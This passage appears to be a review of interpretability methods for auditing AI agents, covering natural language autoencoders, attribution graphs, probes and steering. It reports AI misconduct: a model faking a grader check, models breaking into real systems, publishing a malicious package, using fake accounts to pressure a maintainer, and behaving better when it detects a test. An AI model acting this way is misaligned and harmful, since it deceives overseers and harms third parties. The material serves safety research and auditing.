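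In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the target's activations across the reply. Some described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The descriptions helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but they didn't help it find significantly more of those behaviours. When the auditor could search the invented documents directly, it did well without the descriptions.

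The result improves on the earlier audits, but three details of the set-up limit it. First, the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, but would then find it hard to tell whether a phrase about reward models came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own memory. Second, the researchers picked a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Third, the auditor won if it established that the target *knew* its habits exploited documented biases. To show that this knowledge drives the target's choices, an auditor would have to alter it and see the choices change.

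### When fluent descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the text and found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

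All of these checks concern what is in the text, which anyone can look up. A claim about what the model intends has no such answer key, so the researchers looked for other evidence:

- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a private code.
- They compared some conclusions with other methods. In one case a tool returned a wrong answer to a sum, 492, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph agreed. Words about deception appeared only at the reported answer and not earlier, so the researchers doubted that the model had planned to deceive.
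- They edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering directions. A prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference, made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did.

The last test is the most relevant to goals because the researchers change the model's apparent goal and then observe what the model chooses. The test is also fragile, since the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

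Lek, Xia and colleagues report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more and more unsupported details, whereas Anthropic's team had found a flat rate. They attribute part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they earn the same reward. Their alternative trains on the whole range of activations that a description allows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly criticises the training for comparing each reconstruction with one activation and never with rival candidates, so that a description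 doesn't have to exclude other accounts.

One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for a short final stage of training on the small model Qwen3-8B, using a language model to judge accuracy. Claims about the text became much more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive.

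Bazzani and Mossing also tested something closer to motive. They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to determine this from the description alone. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If this holds up, it is a serious limit, because claims about an agent's goals are mostly claims about what it would do in other circumstances.

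Activation oracles let an investigator ask about a goal directly, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles gave confident, made-up answers based on cues in the question. A verbaliser gets no question, so a goal mentioned in its output is somewhat better evidence.

### Are planted goals easier to find?

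All these audit scores come from goals or behaviours that researchers planted deliberately, and a goal that arises by itself in training may be harder to find. AuditBench raises this concern, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. Training on documents also gives a model words for what it is doing. The model in the 2025 game was trained on extensive text about reward-model bias, so a verbaliser could find a phrase for it, whereas the maze agent had no text describing the corner.

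The AuditBench results suggest that an auditor's success depends heavily on how a goal was planted. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. A goal that arises by itself is probably more like one learned from examples, since nobody describes it to the model.

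The usual defence of planting goals is that an audit can't be scored unless someone knows the right answer. Planting can also make a goal harder to find in one respect, because these models were trained to resist questioning. Many would otherwise have confessed, and an accidental goal might come with no such training. And if a tool fails on planted goals, there is little reason to trust it with subtler ones. These are good reasons to keep running the games, but a success rate of 58% in them is not an estimate for real models. Even the ranking of the tools may not carry over, since it changed with how the targets were trained.

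Audits of real models provide some evidence from outside the games. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and set a variable in its script to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

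The first case has independent confirmation, but it concerns a quirk rather than a goal. The second looks more like a goal, but the descriptions are the only direct evidence of the motive, and one episode doesn't show what the model pursues elsewhere.

Auditors could use the maze agents to test their predictions without planting a goal in a network. The 2021 study trained 15 of these agents, each with the cheese confined to a top-right block of a different size, and nobody chose how they would behave when the cheese was elsewhere. Auditors could examine one network's activations on mazes from its training, predict where it will go when the cheese is outside that block, and then run it to check the prediction.

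## Applying circuit analysis to language-model agents

Circuit analysis is harder for language-model agents because they have no game board onto which researchers could map their activations, their networks have billions of weights, and their current actions may depend on text they wrote several steps earlier. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing circuits in one of the company's commercial models, but it handles only one short prompt and one output token at a time. A 2026 study of a web-browsing agent shows how much harder circuit analysis becomes when the model acts over several steps.

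### Attribution graphs

Most neurons in a language model have several unrelated meanings, so a circuit made of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to do the work of the model's MLP layers with more readable features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. For layer $\ell$,

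$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ contains the feature strengths and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The sum in the second equation lets a feature that reads from layer 3 contribute to the outputs of layer 3 and all later layers. Training penalises prediction errors and feature activity, which leaves roughly a hundred active features per token.

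Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that the easiest cases wouldn't inflate the score. That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the missing part of every MLP output as an unexplained error term and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, but only on that prompt.

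With attention fixed, features influence one another in a simple way. If a feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s\to t}$ connects it to a later feature $t$, its contribution is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If three features had strengths 2, 1 and 0.5 and weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.8, they would contribute 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4 to $t$, for a total input of 1.3. An *attribution graph* maps such contributions for one prompt, from its words to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm discards those with little influence on the output. At the usual setting, it removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A person then groups and labels the remaining nodes.

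The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by altering the same features in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

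### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The researchers also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had expected the model to write word by word without planning, and to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

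The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised that word's score at the end of the line. They also influenced the words before it, for example by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

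When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" as well, it wrote one ending in "green". The same edits at other tokens did not change the last word. The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

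Haiku clearly represents something it will do later and acts on it, judged by the conditions that Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban player. There is less evidence that it evaluates the alternatives. Two candidates were active and the model used one, but no experiment showed it rejecting a candidate because it would have led to a bad line, whereas the Sokoban player dropped a path because it ran into a wall. When the feature for "green" was injected, Haiku wrote a sensible line leading to that word, although it didn't rhyme. Perhaps nothing checks the rhyme after the line break, or perhaps the injected feature was strong enough to override the check.

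Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they make no claim about how common planning is in general. The transcoder may have lacked features for planned words in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are among the successes. Even in those cases, they found a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The tools couldn't handle prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Other groups have since built open versions of the tools. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list one that works on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-1B and Qwen3-4B, so outsiders can now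 repeat this kind of analysis, though on much smaller models than Haiku.

A graph can also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original model and the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers. Features that span several layers can also hide steps. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't. If the original model uses this loop, the simpler cross-layer graph describes the wrong mechanism.

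For agents, the biggest gap is probably that the graphs treat attention weights as fixed. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three lettered options. The graph shows that the model answered B because of features on option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The graphs also explain little when a model copies a word from earlier in its prompt. An agent that picks an action from a list has to choose an option and then copy it, often with far more than a hundred tokens in its prompt.

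### A web agent that invents buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, as it carries out tasks on live websites, with at most ten interactions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. The model had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. The researchers counted any action that wasn't on the list as a hallucination. Of the 2,071 actions they collected from 300 episodes, 32.6% were hallucinations.

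In one episode, the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The model tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the available actions, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Invented elements most often had names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The logit lens showed the late layers settling on these generic words, often predicting the Chinese word for "search" before the English one. The model seems to follow a general idea of how websites work and lose track of which elements this page has.

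A few lines of code can catch this failure by checking whether an action is on the list, so interpretability isn't needed to detect it. But because that check labels each action exactly, the failure is a good test of interpretability tools.

### Predicting and correcting the mistake

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. A probe at layer 18 predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes did better once the model had written its thought and begun the action.

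The probe alone doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the mistake is already determined before the model writes. Some pages may be harder than others, and the researchers don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text of the prompt. A probe that detected pages without a search box, for example, might predict many of the errors before the model had chosen anything.

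Steering gives causal evidence, but it worked best after the model had written its thought, using a different probe trained at the token where the model starts to identify the page element. Adding this probe's "valid" direction at layer 17 fixed 85% of hallucinations and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of hallucinations.

If the rates of 85% and 7% held for all 2,071 actions, steering would leave about 101 of the 675 hallucinations and spoil about 98 of the 1,396 valid actions. The overall error rate would be

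$$0.326\times0.15+0.674\times0.07\approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%, down from 32.6%. Almost half the remaining errors would be ones that the steering had caused. The estimate is rough, because 85% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. The reported percentages also fit a sample of only 41 hallucinations, of which steering fixed 35, so the true rate could easily be ten points lower.

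When the researchers then changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate. The same steering direction now fixed 58% of hallucinations and still spoiled 7% of valid actions, which would give an error rate of about 18% if the model hallucinated as often as before. A direction that represented only "this element isn't on the page" should have worked in both formats, so this one is probably tied to the way the prompt lists its actions.

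A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features didn't help explain the failure. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mainly promoted unrelated tokens. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that dictionaries trained on ordinary text lack features for things that matter mainly to an agent, such as keeping track of a goal. But judging a feature's role by the tokens it promotes can be misleading. For example, the feature for hexadecimal colour codes looked like a second feature for green.

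It is also unclear when an agent forms its plan. Citing *Emergent response planning in LLMs* (2025) among other work, Aghzal and colleagues suggest that a strategy may form gradually over many steps, so that no single step contains a clear record of the decision. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2026) studies how far ahead models plan and whether they consider branches, but Aghzal and colleagues count it among the work still limited to toy environments or fixed inputs.

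### When no small set of components is responsible

A circuit is a useful explanation only if a manageable number of components, working at identifiable positions in the input, produce the decision. Aghzal and colleagues call this assumption *localizability*. It held well enough for GPT-2's name task, where the circuit has 26 attention heads. They searched the web agent for both components and input positions, but found no small set of either.

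They first took valid actions and disturbed one component at a time, either by making an MLP layer's output ten times larger or by adding noise to an attention head. Most components had little effect. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but these didn't resemble the natural mistakes. For example, amplifying the layer-15 MLP made the model write a meaningless string ending in a run of zeros instead of the name of a plausible search box. Amplifying a layer tenfold is so crude that it might produce nonsense whatever the layer normally does, so this is weak evidence about how the natural mistakes arise.

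The researchers also tried more than 40 joint interventions on attention heads and MLP layers. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs of layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinations but made 2.4% of valid actions wrong, which would lower the overall error rate only from 32.6% to about 31%. When they also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27, 27.6% of valid actions became wrong.

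One steering direction can fix most of the mistakes even when no set of components can. This can happen when many components each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream, as the twenty or so heads did in Gao and Gao's study of arbitrary labels. Steering changes the total without showing which components contributed to it.

Aghzal and colleagues tested which part of the input matters by taking cases where the model had written "Search" and adding noise to one stretch of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for noise in the task description. The list therefore affects the choice even when the chosen element isn't on it. Restoring the original activations at the last layer brought back 0.36 of the lost probability, but this would happen in any transformer, because only the output scores come after that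 layer. Restoring the output of attention or an MLP at a single layer brought back at most 0.075.

This still doesn't show which property of the list makes the model write "Search". In a factual question, an investigator can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and see the answer change from Paris to Rome, but a list of page elements has no equivalent word to replace. The relevant part of the input also varies between steps. In about half the valid steps, the model had already used the same element earlier in the episode, so noise in the list didn't change its choice because it could copy the element from its own history.

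### When successive steps are not comparable

Activation patching needs two runs that differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues use *stationarity* for the assumption that an agent's steps are similar enough to provide such pairs. This assumption fails on the web, where each action brings up a new page with a new list of actions, and the agent's history changes too. Activations copied from one step to another would carry all these differences.

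The researchers tried to construct pairs by removing the valid action the model had chosen and rerunning the step. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. When they let both versions continue, the two runs chose the same element at the next step 28% of the time, and only about half of all the words on their two pages appeared on both. Swapping activations between the runs was of little use from then on.

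This problem is less serious for a single decision than for a whole episode. An investigator can save the exact prompt from step five, rename one link, and compare the agent's answers to the two versions without letting it continue. She could also use the 38% of cases where removing an action did cause a hallucination. But these experiments wouldn't explain how the agent arrived at its strategy during steps one to four, because changing an early step may change every page that follows.

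The study covers only one fairly small model, and stronger agents may have mechanisms that are either more or less orderly. No benchmark exists for testing this. Aghzal and colleagues propose building one in which researchers know what triggered each failure and what a correct mechanistic explanation would look like.

### Two research strategies

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team was moving away from complete reverse-engineering, partly because existing techniques struggled with agents, complex environments and long written reasoning. The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a task on which it can measure progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. It still regards reverse-engineering as "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by how much it helps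 with such tasks.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic called their method a stepping stone and thought it quite likely that they would later publish significantly different ones. Anthropic described this kind of research as one of its riskiest investments and one with the highest potential reward. It was also pursuing other approaches, such as real-time monitoring.

The best argument for continuing to seek complete explanations is that a partial one offers little reassurance when it reveals no problem. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would probably miss computations that matter for safety. Showing that an agent has no dangerous goal would require explaining much more of what its network does. They also argued that mechanisms will become harder to guess in advance as models become more capable, and a probe can test only for what someone has already guessed. For example,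 the team hadn't expected the planning they found in the couplet.

Google DeepMind replies that partial understanding has already been useful, and that it sees no sign that the errors of feature dictionaries will go away. It also acknowledges that, under its own approach, a method can do well on the chosen task but fail on the real problem. For instance, a lie detector that only recognises a model's explicit thoughts about lying could pass its test but miss strategic deception.

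Some researchers are pursuing complete explanations by other routes. One is to train networks in which most weights are zero. If a neuron has five inputs instead of 5,000, a person can check every connection, and there is no need for a replacement model. Another is to split the weights of an ordinary trained network into simpler parts,

$$W=W_1+W_2+\dots+W_n$$

chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. Removing the others should then leave the output for that input almost unchanged. Ideally, each part would be a piece of mechanism that researchers could study across many inputs, whereas an attribution graph covers only one.

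A sparse network has to learn its task from scratch, and its circuits may differ from those of the agent people use. Google DeepMind saw some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models. Splitting the weights works on the existing network, so researchers don't have to train a new one. Either method might make the components behind a single token easier to find, but researchers would still have to connect decisions across thousands of tokens and a changing series of web pages.

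The web agent results give some support to both strategies. Steering corrected most of the agent's hallucinations even though nobody knew the circuit behind them, as one would hope under the pragmatic approach. But changing the format of a list removed about a third of the benefit, and the probe's score on the original format did not indicate that this would happen. Someone who knew how the model compares its intended action with the list might have predicted it.

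## Setting internal findings against behavioural tests

The web agent's invented buttons were visible in its behaviour, but researchers found no small set of components responsible for them. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network contained the look-ahead, but its moves didn't show it. An investigator with both internal and behavioural evidence therefore needs to know what each combination of results means.

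| | Behaviour shown | Behaviour not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism found | The Sokoban player builds routes internally and follows them | Leela looks ahead in the forgotten puzzles, then plays another move |
| Mechanism not found | The web agent invents page elements | No clear case |

The evidence in the top-left cell is the strongest because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. A probe may read information that the network never uses, and an agent may pass a test by following rules of thumb. Both methods are less likely to support the same wrong conclusion than either one is alone.

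If researchers find a mechanism but not the behaviour, another part of the network may be overriding it, as in the chess puzzles, or the tests may not include a situation that triggers it. For a harmful routine, either possibility is a reason to keep testing. If they find the behaviour but not the mechanism, developers can still act on it, for instance by blocking actions that aren't on the list, but they have less evidence for predicting where else it will occur.

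Finding neither internal nor behavioural evidence of a routine or goal proves little, partly because the two searches aren't independent. Most circuit tracing starts from an observed, measurable behaviour, so researchers have nothing to trace if the behaviour never appears in testing. The CoinRun agent would have been in this category before anyone moved the coin, because it had never run past a coin and nobody had a reason to look inside it for a tendency to do so. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability, and finding nothing with either method can encourage it.

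### A grid world with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues applied both methods to one agent, OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid. It received the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floor to mazes without loops.

The agent's steps were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. Unlike the cheese-seeking maze agent, this agent therefore doesn't seem to favour one corner.

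The experimenters then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs anyway. In another set of grids, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

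Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. One could also call the key a second goal or a distraction. These runs can't distinguish between the three descriptions, and neither can the probes in the next part of the study, which had no label for keys.

### Judging the agent by its own map

A wrong step may mean the agent isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is mistaken about where things are. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the agent's activations. They gave a probe the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The probe then predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

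A nonlinear probe was correct about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was correct only 39.1% of the time. The decoded maps usually mark several squares around the goal's true position and often omit walls. Still, the most likely square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the correct one, even on the largest grids.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that more than half of the agent's apparent failures to pursue the goal were reasonable moves given its mistaken view of its surroundings.

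But the decoded map also makes some good steps look bad. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of steps were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. If we take the averages at face value, about 8 steps in every 100 were wrong on the real grid but optimal on the decoded one, while about 12 were optimal on the real grid but wrong on the decoded one. A faithful record of the agent's beliefs should fit its steps better than the real grid does.

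Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, the agent's steps fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real grid. They infer that the agent plans under uncertainty about where it is. That may be right, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, so even an agent moving at random would score higher. The 58% should likewise be compared with the share of randomly chosen wrong moves that would be optimal on the same maps.

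The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten steps at once. It got the first step right 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activations recorded before. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences, and from them the decoder got all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time. The rate for random guessing would be 0.1%, though a decoder that knew only the rough direction of the goal would also beat chance. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to start with a coarse picture of the grid and the route, and to represent little more than its next move by the time it has finished reasoning.

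It is still unclear whether the agent uses this map to choose its moves. Patching activations at a single layer, at the positions where the map had been decoded with probes, did not change its moves. Patching changed them only when applied across all layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid would change the moves of almost any agent that reads the grid, so this result doesn't show that the map in particular affects the moves.

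### When the model recognises the test

Behaviour can mislead mainly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measured how often models would continue sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI asked readers to interpret these results cautiously because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated and the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7's rate of zero may mean that it wouldn't continue sabotage, or that it noticed the test.

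A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone, and behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) saw both effects in cybersecurity exercises, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Models that wrote about a possible alignment test generally held back from attacking, while models that did attack often wrote that their targets were simulated.

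Reading a model's reasoning reveals evaluation awareness only when the model puts it into words. Researchers with access to the activations can also look for unspoken awareness and suppress it to see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour there had depended partly on the suppressed patterns. But the altered model may not behave as the normal one does in ordinary use, because the same patterns may also represent a more general suspicion that something is wrong, and a model with less of that suspicion might behave worse in any setting.

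During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text descriptions. Some descriptions indicated that the model represented the situation as a test, though its output did not mention one. Someone reading only the transcripts would have classed those cases as showing no test awareness. The descriptions can include invented details, so a single mention of a test is weak evidence. Such mentions would be stronger evidence if they were common in tests and rare in ordinary conversations.

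### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

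Mythos 5 wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this. In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. In its new assessment, Anthropic examined whether the model had really misread its situation.

The transcript gave reason for doubt. Researchers showed each output from the incident separately to copies of Mythos 5, without the history. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

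Researchers also edited the evidence and replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload. With stronger signs of a real internet, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays either way. When one line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

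These results show that the model's written doubts had little influence on what it did. They don't show what it took to be true while it was writing "simulation", and this is where the researchers turned to its activations. They used two tools:

- Natural language autoencoders produced a "this is real" description at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the written reasoning called the environment simulated.
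- The template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated. In comparable text the figure was 8.2%.

Anthropic calls this inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. The template lens result at least has a comparison, although the difference is small. The 19% is harder to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would produce "real" in an exercise that truly was simulated. One of the descriptions mentions a "real Stripe Checkout page", which could just mean that the page worked.

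The autoencoders also described some of the model's answers to later questions as rationalisation. They did so reliably for 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing a justification for continuing, so the description may only restate the text.

The researchers looked for a control when studying a second, unreleased model, which had broken into the systems of several third parties. When asked whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, the model's answer was no in 225 of 300 cases, but it then carried on with its task in 210 of those 225. Ten of the 210 answers gave a reliable rationalisation signal. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped gave none. However, if the control was the 15 remaining answers to the same question, a signal this rare would be absent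 from all 15 about half the time by chance, so its absence would be weak evidence of a difference.

Replays alone, with no analysis of activations, were enough to explain a third case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. The model knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. It engaged with the company's website in about 69% of unmodified replays and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing an established business. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

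Internal evidence had also given some warning. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive. Yet the company says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident. The analyses covered what the model represented while it misbehaved. No one could tell from them how far it would go in an exercise that lasted many hours and gave mixed signals about what was real, and no pre-release test had included such an exercise.

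### The UK cybertesting incident

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in tests run by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team found the problem by noticing unusual data transfers, so the discovery came from neither a behavioural score nor an internal tool. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

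The model had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", and AISI wanted to know whether it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this behaviourally. In long runs like this one, the model reads a summary of its earlier work when its context fills up. The researchers stopped the run just before the malicious submission and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it about the maintainer.

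After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models also often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

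A mistaken belief is therefore a poor explanation for the attack, at least if the model's answers reflect what it believes. They may not, because answering a question is a different situation from carrying out a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but say they would need details of the training to check. Internal evidence would rule out ignorance more firmly than any interview could if the activations represented the maintainer as a real person during the attack and strengthening that representation didn't stop the model.

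Newer Claude models did better in these scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because of better training or awareness of the test. There is some evidence for each explanation. Anthropic found in September that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays, wrote more often that it might be undergoing an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised the simulation.

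Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the newer models would be a more direct test. If the attacks returned when researchers suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness, but not when they made random changes of the same size, awareness would explain much of the improvement. If the attacks did not return, better training would be a more likely explanation.

### How far one finding should move an investigator

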